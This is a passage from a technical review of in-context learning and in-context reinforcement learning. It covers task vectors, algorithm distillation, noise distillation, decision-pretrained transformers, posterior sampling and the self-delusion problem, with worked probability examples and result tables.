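A very low prior for swapped labels could explain a late switch. In line with this, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model adopted swapped labels, but only after many more examples than it needed to adopt a new persona. A low prior cannot explain a permanent plateau, however, because consistent evidence eventually outweighs any prior above zero. Kossen and colleagues found plateaus even when they fit as many examples as possible into the prompt. They also found that models gave more weight to examples near the end of the prompt, which would limit how much evidence can build up. Later tests have found other departures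 from Bayes' rule.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated *task recognition*, which finds a known task, from *task learning*, which picks up a mapping that was not in the training text. They measured recognition by giving the examples random labels, and learning by using arbitrary symbols as labels, reassigned for every prompt. Recognition worked even in a model with 350 million parameters and hardly improved with model size or more examples, while learning improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary labels as with the normal ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining.

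Kossen and colleagues tested models on a mapping that none could have seen in training. They gave the models private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked who had written each one. Llama 2 models did clearly better than chance and improved with more examples.

These results rule out a model that can only choose from a list of fully specified tasks. They are still consistent with a model that chooses among broader possibilities, such as "each symbol stands for one kind of review" or "two people with different styles wrote these messages", and fills in the details from the prompt. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could similarly handle new concepts by combining familiar content with general operations such as copying and reordering.

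### Where the network might carry the task

The evidence so far comes from models' outputs, but if a network infers a task before acting on it, something inside the network should represent that task. At each layer, a transformer computes a list of numbers, or *vector*, for every position in its input. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested whether one such vector could replace all the examples in a prompt.

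One of their prompts pairs foods with colours: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replaced corn with an unrelated item, plum, so that the vector at the last arrow would not contain the answer for corn, and copied that vector from a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without examples and overwrote the vector at the arrow with the copy. Across 18 simple tasks, this preserved about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the models had with examples, while models without examples or a copied vector reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

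The copied vector could override examples in the prompt. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the vector came from a prompt about "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. Hendel and colleagues called such vectors *task vectors*.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular *attention heads*, the units that move information between positions. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they summed the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect to form a *function vector*. Adding this vector while the model processed a prompt without examples raised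 accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. For Llama 2 70B, a vector from 100 heads raised it from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When prompted with 'The word "x", means', where x stands for a real word, GPT-J gave the word's opposite 1.5 per cent of the time. Adding the vector for opposites raised this to 55.2 per cent.

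Both experiments show that a compact internal signal can determine which task a model performs, but not that the signal represents a posterior probability. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, which would make it more like a summary of the evidence than the name of a task.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can also hold information about the task without using it to answer. A simple decoder could identify the task from vectors throughout the prompt. But only vectors at certain positions, chiefly the colon just before an answer, could make the model perform the task when copied into a prompt without examples. In 12 of 14 simple tasks, these vectors worked better when they came from prompts with more examples,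 as expected if the model accumulates evidence about the task. The exceptions were two counting tasks, where vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the model's normal accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks may need computation that a single vector cannot hold.

This makes it harder to search for leakage, because doing so requires measuring the network's own estimate of the task. A decoder may recover the correct task from a vector that has no effect on the answer.

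### From the topic to the author

A document's text depends on its author as well as its topic. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, extended the hidden variable to the author's beliefs, desires and intentions. In his model of how text arises, an author with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I to communicate something, and the intention produces the text U:

$$(B,D)\sim p_{\text{agent}},\qquad I\sim p(I\mid B,D),\qquad U\sim p(U\mid I)$$

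Here "∼" means "is drawn from". A language model is trained only on U, but it can predict the rest of a document better if it infers what sort of author wrote the beginning. Andreas claims that language models sometimes make such inferences and that these inferences affect the text they generate. He does not claim that the model as a whole holds any of these beliefs, since its training text comes from people who disagree with each other.

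Andreas's first demonstration uses an imaginary encyclopedia with three equally common kinds of author. One kind believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements by one author without saying which kind the author is. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles. After five statements, a simple decoder could identify the kind of author from the network's memory state with 98 per cent accuracy.

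No reader could do much better than that. If the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, an author of the third kind writes five statements from the same set with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. An ideal reader would mistake these authors for one of the other kinds, and so be wrong about 2 per cent of the time (1/3 × 1/16).

Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state from articles by authors who believed A. The network wrote like one of these authors in 89 per cent of cases, and like an author who believed both sets in the rest. Changing the internal state changed the behaviour, as it did with task vectors.

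For evidence from real text, Andreas drew on earlier experiments. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose value predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was positive. Holding that unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues edited a transformer's representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, and the model then never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out.

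The evidence about goals is weaker. TruthfulQA is a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a standard prompt, a language model answered about 38 per cent truthfully. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to be truthful, the figure rose to 58 per cent. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20 per cent. Neither prompt contained facts about the test questions, so the difference came from how the model used what it had already learned. It may have inferred an author who wanted to tell the truth, or matched the style of careful writing without representing anyone's goal. Nobody changed an internal representation of the goal to see whether the answers changed too, as Radford and colleagues had done for sentiment.

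Even with Professor Smith in the prompt, 42 per cent of the answers were not truthful. Andreas distinguishes two sources of such errors. A model may infer the author's state incorrectly, or infer it correctly but fail to write accordingly. The same distinction separates misread evidence from leakage, and it comes up again in later experiments on personas. A simpler possibility in TruthfulQA is that the model lacked the information needed to answer.

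## 2022: algorithm distillation

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers to continue the *learning histories* of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A learning history is the full record of an algorithm's observations, actions and rewards while it learns one task. The writers in Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia held the same beliefs throughout each article, whereas the algorithm that produces a learning history improves along the way. In new tasks, the transformers improved from one episode to the next with their weights fixed. Moeini and colleagues credit this work with coining the term "in-context reinforcement learning".

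Decision Transformer (2021) and DeepMind's Gato (2022) were transformers trained to predict recorded actions, but neither improved by trial and error, and Gato needed an expert's demonstration in its prompt to adapt to a new task. Laskin and colleagues suspected that the training data was the reason. Some recordings came from experts that had already finished learning. Others came from agents that were still learning, but the transformer's context was too short to capture their improvement. In Decision Transformer's Atari experiments, the context held 10 to 17 steps of games that can last for thousands.

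### From learning histories to a learner

Algorithm distillation starts with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, called the *source*. The researchers draw a task at random, train a new agent on it with the source algorithm until the agent solves the task, and save the full training history. They repeat this for many tasks, which gives N histories of T steps each.

They then train a transformer to predict every action in these histories from what came before it. The loss is

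$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\!\left(a^{(n)}_t \mid h^{(n)}_{t-1},\,o^{(n)}_t\right)$$

Here θ stands for the transformer's weights, h for the history up to the previous step and o for the current observation. A language model's loss has the same form, with tokens in place of actions. Whole histories are too long for a transformer to process, so it trains on stretches of c consecutive steps, long enough to span several episodes.

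At test time, the transformer starts a new task with an empty context. It samples an action from its own prediction, the environment returns a reward and a new observation, and all three are added to the context. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out. RL² produces similar behaviour by training to maximise reward. The transformer in algorithm distillation is not trained to maximise reward and doesn't act in an environment until the test.

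### Why copying a learner produces improvement

Suppose the source algorithm is learning task A in the room, where the goal is on the left. It goes left on 50 per cent of its visits in the first episode, 60 per cent in the second and 70 per cent in the third. A network with the first two episodes in its context could predict left with their average probability, 0.55. Its average loss in the third episode would be 0.66 per action, compared with 0.61 if it predicted 0.7. The 0.7 prediction is also a better policy than any in the context. To make it, the network has to infer which way the algorithm's policy is shifting. The rewards are the best evidence for this, since the same algorithm shifts towards the right in task B.

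During the test, the network takes the actions it predicts. If it goes left 70 per cent of the time in one episode, that episode enters the context, and the natural continuation is to go left 80 per cent of the time in the next.

Records of experts contain no such trend. To isolate the trend's effect, Laskin and colleagues trained a second transformer, with the same architecture and equally long contexts, only on expert behaviour, a method they call *expert distillation*. An expert's first step already reveals the task, so the rewards add no information about it. A network trained on these records has to guess at the start of a new task, and if it treats its own step as an expert's, it will repeat that guess however often it fails.

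The essay *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* gives a similar explanation. Every episode in the expert data ends in a reward, so the network has no chance to learn what to do when no reward comes.

### What the distilled learners could do

The first test was a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. Rewards were more likely on odd-numbered arms in 95 per cent of the training cases, and on even-numbered arms in 95 per cent of the test cases. The source algorithm was UCB (upper confidence bound), a hand-designed rule that pulls the arm with the highest plausible payout, which favours rarely tried arms because their payouts are less certain. Algorithm distillation and RL² both learned well in cases similar to the training ones. When rewards were more likely on the even arms, algorithm distillation still did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and expert distillation did much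 worse.

The difference makes sense because an agent trained to maximise reward benefits from trying odd arms first, and this habit hurts it when the even arms are better. UCB has no preference between odd and even arms, so a faithful copy of it has none either.

The other tests involved finding something invisible:

- **Dark Room** is a 9×9 grid with a goal in one cell. The agent sees only its own coordinates, has 20 steps per episode and gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the goal. A harder version has a 17×17 grid and pays only once per episode.
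- **Dark Key-to-Door** hides a key and a door in a 9×9 grid. The agent gets one reward for finding the key and another for then reaching the door. There are 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations, and the transformer saw fewer than 2,000 of them in training.
- **Watermaze** is a three-dimensional arena in which the agent sees images of 72 by 96 pixels and looks for a hidden platform. Coloured patterns on the walls help it to remember places.

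For the grids, the researchers collected 2,000 histories from A3C, which trains one policy on the experience of many copies of the agent running in parallel, here 100. For Watermaze, they ran 16 copies in parallel and collected 4,000 histories from DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action.

Algorithm distillation improved in context in every environment. It matched the final performance of RL² in the grid environments and came within 13 per cent of it on Watermaze, although RL² was trained for a billion steps. Expert distillation stayed flat or got worse, except in Dark Key-to-Door, where it improved slightly. Each episode there begins in a random cell, so the agent sometimes started near the key and found it by chance.

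In another experiment, the researchers began with a context containing part of the source algorithm's learning history on an unseen Dark Room task, taken from stages ranging from nearly random to nearly expert. Expert distillation roughly maintained the level of performance in its context. Algorithm distillation improved from every starting point until it was close to optimal, and it got there sooner from a better start. Copying the behavior in the context would explain expert distillation's result but not algorithm distillation's improvement.

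### How much of a learning algorithm is it?

Algorithm distillation did not work with a short context. The first signs of improvement appeared when the context was about as long as one episode, and nearly optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. With a context of about one episode, an agent starting a new episode can still see most of the previous one.

The number of training tasks also mattered. In Dark Key-to-Door, transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not learn in context on new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 episodes, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 performed best. With few tasks, a network can presumably predict actions well by memorising the goals.

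The essay on Laskin and colleagues' paper still gives reasons to doubt that the transformers learned a general algorithm. In Dark Room, an agent could succeed with a much simpler rule, which is to return to the goal if an earlier episode reached it and wander otherwise. The essay points out that the "tasks" differ only in where the goal is. The evidence would be more convincing if an agent trained in Dark Room could learn a very different task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

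This objection is strong for Dark Room, where a single reward identifies the goal. An agent that inferred the task by Bayes' rule would also return to the place where it was rewarded, so success there cannot distinguish a general learning algorithm from task inference or from the simple rule. Success on the bandit is harder to explain this way if, as in the similar bandits of RL², a good arm sometimes gives no reward. One reward then gives little information about an arm, and a learner has to keep something like an average for each arm.

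### Learning faster than the source

The transformer learned from much less experience than the algorithm it was trained to imitate. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to how they recorded the histories. When A3C runs 100 copies of an agent, all of them contribute to the improvement, but each history contains the experience of only one. A transformer that improves as quickly as one of these histories therefore uses about a hundredth of the data.

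They got a similar gain without parallel copies. They trained A3C with a single agent on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept only every tenth episode, so each history showed in 200 episodes what the agent had taken 2,000 to learn. The transformer trained on these shortened histories learned much faster than A3C.

This speedup has a limit, because the context must contain enough information to justify each larger step. Later experiments used artificial learning histories, whose pace could be set directly. In Key-to-Door, transformers did best when the improvement took 2,000 episodes. They did worse at 200, where the histories contained too little exploration, and at 4,000 or more, where the change within one context was probably too small to detect.

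The source algorithm still reached slightly higher final performance than the transformer trained to imitate it. However, the source algorithm trains a separate network for each task, while the transformer handles all of them with one set of weights.

### Inferring the task and the learner's stage

What does a distilled transformer infer from its context? Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive the policy with the lowest possible loss:

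$$\pi(a\mid D)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau\mid D)\,P_{\text{source}}(a\mid D,\tau)$$

Here D includes the current observation. The derivation is the one Ortega and colleagues used for prediction, and the result looks like the gating formula with the source's behaviour in place of the best policy for each task. Ma and colleagues conclude that algorithm distillation performs posterior sampling.

The formula is correct, but the conclusion needs qualifying, because the posterior over tasks drops out when D contains the source algorithm's whole history. The source has no access to the task either and chooses its actions from that history alone, so $P_{\text{source}}(a\mid D,\tau)$ is the same for every τ, and the posterior probabilities sum to one. A perfect copy of UCB needs only each arm's pull count and rewards, not the probability that the good arms are odd-numbered. This is consistent with algorithm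 distillation's success when the good arms moved.

Task inference becomes necessary when the context leaves out something that shaped the source's behaviour. In the grid experiments it left out a lot. The transformer saw only the last few episodes, while the source's weights reflected all of them, including those of the other 99 copies. To predict the next action, the transformer therefore has to infer what the source had learned by then. This depends on the task and on how far the learning had progressed. Writing k for the learner's stage and $\pi_{\tau,k}$ for its policy at that stage in task τ, the best prediction is approximately

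$$\pi(a\mid s,D)=\sum_{\tau,k}p(\tau,k\mid D)\,\pi_{\tau,k}(a\mid s)$$

The inferred task determines which goal the agent pursues, and the inferred stage determines how competently it does so.

Suppose that early learners reach the goal in one episode out of ten and late learners in nine out of ten, and that the training data contain equal numbers of both. If the context contains one successful episode, the probability that it came from a late learner is 0.9. The episode also shows where the goal is, so the network can skip the stages in between and act like a late learner. This may be another reason why distilled learners are faster than their sources.

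The same inference can also make the network perform worse. If a late learner fails once and the context shows only that failure, the probability of an early learner is 0.9, and the network starts to act like one. Its poor actions then enter the context as further evidence of an early learner. A complete history would prevent this, because its length alone would identify a late learner.

*Towards Monotonic Improvement in In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such relapses. On several Dark Room tasks, a distilled agent's reward rose and then fell, sometimes without recovering, although the learners in its training data had improved steadily. The paper calls the cause *contextual ambiguity*. An unlucky action makes the context resemble the history of a weaker policy, so the agent may infer the task correctly but misjudge its own level of skill.

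### Telling the agent its stage

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues put an estimate of the stage into the context. During training, each step includes a *context value*, the average reward of the source's policy at that point. This value is unknown during the test, so they tried two substitutes. One version of the network predicts it from the context. The other takes it from a fixed schedule that rises with time. An unlucky episode cannot lower the scheduled value, but the schedule does not account for how hard the task is.

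They also analysed when an imperfect estimate helps. In their model, the estimate raises the posterior probability of the correct stage if its error is less than half the gap in average reward between that stage and the closest other one. With the success rates above, 0.1 and 0.9, any error below 0.4 is small enough. They claim that the policy must then be closer to the source's, but this does not follow, because their proof compares only upper bounds on the two distances.

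The experiments used Minigrid, a collection of grid worlds in which the agent sees a small area around it. For each of six task types, Zhang and colleagues trained on 400 layouts and tested on 20 new ones. Each cell of the table gives the average reward per episode, followed by the percentage of episodes whose reward was at least 5 per cent lower than the previous episode's. The third column is for noise distillation, which trains on artificial histories.

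| Type of task | Algorithm distillation | Noise distillation | Value predicted from context | Value from schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross lava, harder | 0.918 / 3.7 | 0.902 / 6.1 | 0.921 / 5.2 | 0.934 / 2.4 |
| Cross lava, easier | 0.937 / 2.1 | 0.918 / 3.5 | 0.943 / 1.6 | 0.944 / 0.8 |
| Get past walls, small room | 0.929 / 3.4 | 0.152 / 81.4 | 0.945 / 1.6 | 0.942 / 1.4 |
| Get past walls, large room | 0.865 / 15.8 | 0.138 / 73.7 | 0.902 / 13.2 | 0.897 / 13.7 |
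| Clear and unlock a door, fetch an object | 0.911 / 2.5 | 0.219 / 84.0 | 0.955 / 1.8 | 0.952 / 1.0 |
| Unlock a door | 0.940 / 4.9 | 0.042 / 86.6 | 0.966 / 0.2 | 0.961 / 0.6 |

Both versions earned more reward than plain algorithm distillation on all six tasks, though often by only one or two hundredths. Relapses became rarer in every case except one. The version that predicts the value from the context relapsed more often on the harder lava task. Its prediction relies on the same misleading context, so it can still have the original problem. Relapses hardly decreased in the largest room, where contextual ambiguity may not be their main cause.

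The number has to be informative. The agent did significantly worse when Zhang and colleagues trained the network to predict the number but kept it out of the context. It also did much worse when they replaced the schedule with random numbers.

They also trained one network on all six types and tested it on four others, including a maze of four rooms. Plain algorithm distillation performed well, and the context value improved its results further. This partly answers the essay's challenge, since these tasks differ in more than the position of a goal. However, two of the new types required a key and a door, as did two of the old ones.

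### A longer memory

Keeping more of the history also reduces the ambiguity. Ma and colleagues' version compresses older steps into a fixed number of vectors and keeps only recent steps in full. They tested it on a bandit with an interruption: 50 pulls, then a run of meaningless steps without reward, then 50 more pulls on the same arms. With a short context, ordinary algorithm distillation lost the early pulls and had to explore again. With a context longer than the whole training history, it retained what it had learned about the arms after 50 meaningless steps, the number used in training, but did much worse after 100 or 200. The compressed version performed about as well as UCB at both longer delays. In Dark Room, it also earned more reward than ordinary algorithm distillation, with about a fifth of the computation per action.

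### Histories without a learner

Collecting thousands of learning histories takes a lot of computation. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) showed that a transformer can learn from imitations of them. They took a working policy and made it act at random with probability ε, which started at 1 in each history and fell gradually to 0. The resulting histories look like those of a learning agent, although the policy itself did not learn. Transformers trained on them learned to find new goals in Dark Room, Key-to-Door and Watermaze.

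The policy did not even have to be good. When Zisman and colleagues stopped lowering ε early, so that the best behaviour in the data was still noisy, the transformers went well beyond it:

| Environment | Best policy in the data | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

A perfect imitator would have reproduced the remaining noise and performed no better than the data. The transformer may have done better because purposeful actions are more regular than random ones, and so easier to learn. It still needed to see success often enough. In Key-to-Door, it failed to learn from a policy that earned 15 per cent of the best possible reward, because the data contained too few examples of an agent reaching the door.

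Unlike a real learner's actions, a noisy expert's actions depend on the goal's location from the beginning, so the posterior stays in the formula even when the context is complete. A transformer trained on these histories could therefore wrongly treat its own early steps as evidence about the goal. Noise distillation still succeeded in Zisman and colleagues' tests, but in Minigrid it collapsed on four of the six types of task. This pattern is puzzling because it did well at crossing lava but failed at the easier task of getting past ordinary walls.

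Researchers can also build a teacher that searches without knowing the goal. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, did this for tasks in which some actions carry a cost and the agent has a cost budget. In earlier work, transformers distilled from a cost-aware learning algorithm had adapted badly, and in two simulated running tasks their total reward stayed below zero in every episode. The new teacher explores until it receives its first reward or, in the running tasks, its first cost, and then switches to an expert policy that uses what the search found. It uses only information that the transformer will also have, so its actions cannot reveal a goal it has not yet discovered.

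Kwon and colleagues also varied the teacher's budget from one history to the next, so that the transformer trained on both more and less cautious searches. Compared with a fixed budget, this raised reward and lowered cost in two of the five environments, Dark Room and one of the running tasks. During the test, a further correction made actions less likely if the network predicted a high cost for them, and it became stricter after each episode that went over budget. This correction lowered the average cost in all five environments but also lowered the final reward in four.

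## 2023: decision-pretrained transformers and posterior sampling

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict the best action in a state, given some experience from the same task. Unlike algorithm distillation, this method doesn't need records of an agent improving. The resulting *decision-pretrained transformer* (DPT) explores new tasks and improves at them, although it wasn't trained to explore. Lee and colleagues also proved that an ideally trained DPT performs posterior sampling, and so acts by the gating formula.

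### Training on the best action

To make one training example, the researchers draw a task τ and collect a dataset D of n interactions in it, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. They then draw a query state s without regard to the task and look up the optimal action a* for that state in τ. The transformer sees s and D, but not τ. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log M_\theta\!\left(a^*\mid s,\,D_j\right)$$

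Here $M_\theta$ is the transformer's prediction and $D_j$ contains the first j interactions, so the network learns to predict from few interactions as well as from many. The interactions can come from an agent that acts at random, since only the label a* requires someone who can solve the task.

Offline, the trained model receives a fixed dataset from a new task and takes the most probable action in each state. Online, it starts with an empty dataset, samples each action from its predicted probabilities, and adds each episode to the dataset when the episode ends.

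Sampling makes the online version explore. In the room with two possible goals, an ideal model that has received one reward on the left still goes right one time in ten. It explores less as the evidence builds up.

### Bandits and a dark room

The first test was a bandit with five arms. Each arm's average payout was a random number between 0 and 1, individual payouts varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.3, and datasets contained up to 500 pulls. Offline, DPT chose better arms than a rule that picks the arm with the highest average so far. A few lucky pulls of a rarely tried arm can mislead that rule. DPT did about as well as Thompson sampling, the bandit version of posterior sampling. Online, it matched both Thompson sampling and UCB over 500 pulls. It also coped with noise levels absent from its training data and with payouts that were always 0 or 1.

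In the second test, the ten arms were related. Each arm had two fixed features, and its average payout was a weighted sum of them, with weights that changed from task to task. Pulling one arm therefore gave information about the others. The training datasets came from a version of Thompson sampling that treated the arms as unrelated. DPT did much better than this source and nearly matched LinUCB, a form of UCB that receives the features in advance. DPT could do better than a faithful copy of its source because its labels came from the solved tasks, and predicting them well requires using whatever structure the tasks share.

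For Dark Room, Lee and colleagues used a grid of 10 by 10 cells with 100 steps per episode. They trained on 80 goals and tested on the other 20. An agent that knew the goal would earn about 90 on average, because a random cell is on average nine steps from the corner where the agent starts. In the offline test, DPT earned 61.5 when its context held data from random movement, which had itself earned an average of 1.1. DPT went straight to the goal when the data included a visit to it, so most of the shortfall probably comes from datasets without such a visit. With an expert's data, DPT was nearly optimal.

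Algorithm distillation did worse than DPT with random data. Lee and colleagues explain that algorithm distillation learns to produce a better policy than the one in its context, but not necessarily the best policy. However, they gave it only one episode of context, and Laskin and colleagues had found that it needs two to four to learn nearly optimally. Online, DPT solved the held-out tasks faster than algorithm distillation and ended with more reward than RL², which had four episodes to adapt.

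In another version of Dark Room, the goal stayed in a corner and the researchers shuffled the effects of the five actions. From 100 recorded steps, DPT found the optimal policy for all 20 held-out arrangements. It can therefore infer what a task's actions do as well as where its goal is.

### Why the best predictor samples from the posterior

Of the training examples from the room in which D is a single rewarded visit to the left, nine in ten come from task A and have the label "left", so the prediction with the lowest loss is left with probability 0.9. As in the 2019 theory of agents trained on expert actions, the best prediction weights each task's best policy by the task's posterior probability:

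$$P(a^*\mid s,D)=\sum_\tau p(\tau\mid D)\,\pi^*_\tau(a^*\mid s)$$

This is the gating formula. The researchers drew the query state independently of the task, so it does not change the posterior. In a bandit, where every episode is a single pull, sampling an action from this mixture is posterior sampling, which completes the proof.

The argument assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly. Lee and colleagues cite a result that the best-fitting model's average squared error is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. Because this error is averaged over the training data, it can be small even if the model makes large errors on rare datasets. The result also assumes that training finds the best fit. Chen and colleagues later found that trained models violate conditions that any posterior sampler must meet.

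### Keeping to one task within an episode

In longer episodes, a model that samples a new action at every step departs from posterior sampling, because it in effect draws a new task each time. Posterior sampling draws one task at the start of an episode and follows the best policy for that task to the end.

Suppose that the two possible goals are now three steps to the left and three steps to the right of the middle, and that an episode lasts three steps. With no evidence, a posterior sampler picks a side and always reaches the end on that side. A robot that redraws the task at every step reaches an end only if all three draws match, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. In the other three quarters of episodes, it stays near the middle and learns nothing. If the goals were ten steps away and episodes lasted ten steps, it would reach an end in only one episode out of 512. Evidence helps,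 but even when the posterior probability of A is 0.9, the robot reaches an end in only 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73 per cent of three-step episodes.

To fix this, Lee and colleagues gave the theoretical version of DPT a second input, a history ξ of the states and actions so far in the current episode. In training, ξ contains random states with the optimal action for each, all from the same task as the query. An ideal network therefore treats every action in ξ as an expert's:

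$$p(\tau\mid D,\xi)\;\propto\;p(\tau\mid D)\prod_{i}\pi^*_\tau(a_i\mid s_i)$$

When the model acts, ξ contains its own actions. After a first step to the left, the product is 1 for task A and 0 for task B, so the robot continues left.

The formula correctly gives the probability that a posterior sampler drew each task, given its actions so far in the episode, even though the robot has learned nothing about the real goal from its own step. Theorem 1 follows step by step. The first action has the same probabilities under both methods. If the actions up to some step do too, then both methods choose the next action from the same mixture of best policies with the same weights. Whole episodes therefore have the same probabilities. At the end of an episode, the model empties ξ and adds the episode to D, where only the outcomes count as evidence.

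The Dark Room experiments did not use ξ. Lee and colleagues describe the simpler model as a convenient approximation and acknowledge that it differs from true posterior sampling.

### What the regret bound covers

*Regret* is the reward that an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. By combining Theorem 1 with a known result for posterior sampling, Lee and colleagues obtained a limit on DPT's expected regret over K episodes. For tasks with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and average rewards between 0 and 1, it is of the order of

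$$\mathcal{C}\,H^{3/2}\,S\,\sqrt{AK},\qquad \mathcal{C}\;\ge\;\frac{p_{\text{test}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{train}}(\tau)}\ \text{ for every }\tau$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Because the total grows with the square root of K, the limit on the average loss per episode shrinks. With 100 times as many episodes, it is a tenth as large.

The factor C accounts for tasks that are more common in the test than in training. The known result limits the average regret over training tasks. Each task's test probability is at most C times its training probability, so the average regret over test tasks is at most C times that limit. If only one training task in 100 was A and every test task is A, then C is 100. This limit is for the worst case, and the actual regret can be much lower. In the first version of the room, three rewards on the left were enough to raise the robot's probability for A from a prior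 of 0.01 to 0.88.

For a task that never occurred in training, the ratio has a zero in the denominator, so no finite C exists and the guarantee does not apply. The 20 held-out goals in Dark Room are such tasks. An exact posterior sampler with a prior over the 80 training goals would assign each held-out goal zero probability and reach one only while heading for a training goal. If it received a reward there, the posterior would be undefined, because none of the training tasks could have produced that reward. DPT still found the held-out goals, so it generalised in a way the theorem does not cover. As with algorithm distillation, returning to wherever a reward appeared would have been enough to succeed.

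### Records that give the task away

The theorem also restricts where the dataset can come from. Write μ for the policy that collected it. The posterior that a network learns from such datasets is

$$p(\tau\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\tau)\prod_i \mu(a_i\mid s_i,D_{i-1},\tau)\;p(r_i,s'_i\mid s_i,a_i,\tau)$$

Lee and colleagues call the data *compliant* if each action depends only on the current state and the earlier part of the dataset. The factor μ is then the same for every task and cancels, so only rewards and state changes count as evidence about the task. All compliant sources that cover the same possible datasets, such as random movement and Thompson sampling, therefore lead to the same ideal model.

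Suppose instead that the records come from people who know where the goal is and visit its side 80 per cent of the time. One record shows an unrewarded visit to the left. The lack of reward favours B by 9 to 1, but the choice of left favours A by 4 to 1, so the posterior of A is 0.31 instead of 0.1. This is correct for these records, but a model trained on them will make an error when it is given the actions of someone who doesn't know the goal, because it will still count the choice of left as evidence for A.

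Lee and colleagues trained a second bandit model on datasets in which the best arm appeared more often than chance. It behaved like a rule that avoids rarely pulled arms. On new datasets with many expert pulls, where this strategy works better, the second model outperformed the first.

Compliance is easy to break by accident. In one experiment, the datasets and labels both came from running PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 1,000 episodes on each training goal. PPO's complete history would be compliant, but a late episode on its own is not, because the agent heads for a goal it found in earlier episodes, which the dataset leaves out. The resulting model still performed about as well as the original. In Dark Room, an episode that reaches the goal also contains the reward, so the extra evidence in the actions may make little difference.

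The danger is greatest when a model reads its own actions as an expert's, like a robot that takes its own first step to the left as proof of task A. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, had analysed this error two years earlier and called it *self-delusion*. The remedy is to leave the probability of the model's own action out of Bayes' rule:

$$\underbrace{p(\tau\mid a,r)\propto p(\tau)\,p(a\mid\tau)\,p(r\mid\tau,a)}_{\text{an expert's action}}\qquad \underbrace{p(\tau\mid \mathrm{do}(a),r)\propto p(\tau)\,p(r\mid\tau,a)}_{\text{the model's own action}}$$

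The notation do(a) marks an action that the model chose without knowing the task.

The delusion can persist even when pulls go unrewarded. In a bandit with five arms, the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If a model counts its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds of that arm being best, relative to any other arm, by 6. The lack of a reward divides those odds by 3, so an unrewarded pull still doubles them. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, the deluded model settled on a wrong arm. With the corrected formula, it ended up mostly on the best arm in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the doubling explains how the model can settle on a wrong arm.

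More records would not fix this, because the expert's knowledge shaped all of them. The 2021 paper's solution is the training scheme from the 2019 theory, in which the agent acts and the expert only supplies the target. DPT separates the two roles in the same way, using the expert's knowledge only in the label. The dataset can come from any source that acts without that knowledge, so the model does not have to act during training.

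Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to language models, whose context mixes the user's words with the model's own. They imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers. They expect this mixing to do little harm when the rest of the context makes the hidden task clear, and more when the task is ambiguous.

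The history ξ in Theorem 1 is a deliberate use of the same kind of update. It keeps the robot walking towards one goal, and the model then discards it so it can't distort the next episode. A language model has no such reset within a conversation. Treating its earlier sentences as evidence about their author could help it stay in character, but could also entrench a character it adopted by mistake.

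### One theory for both training methods

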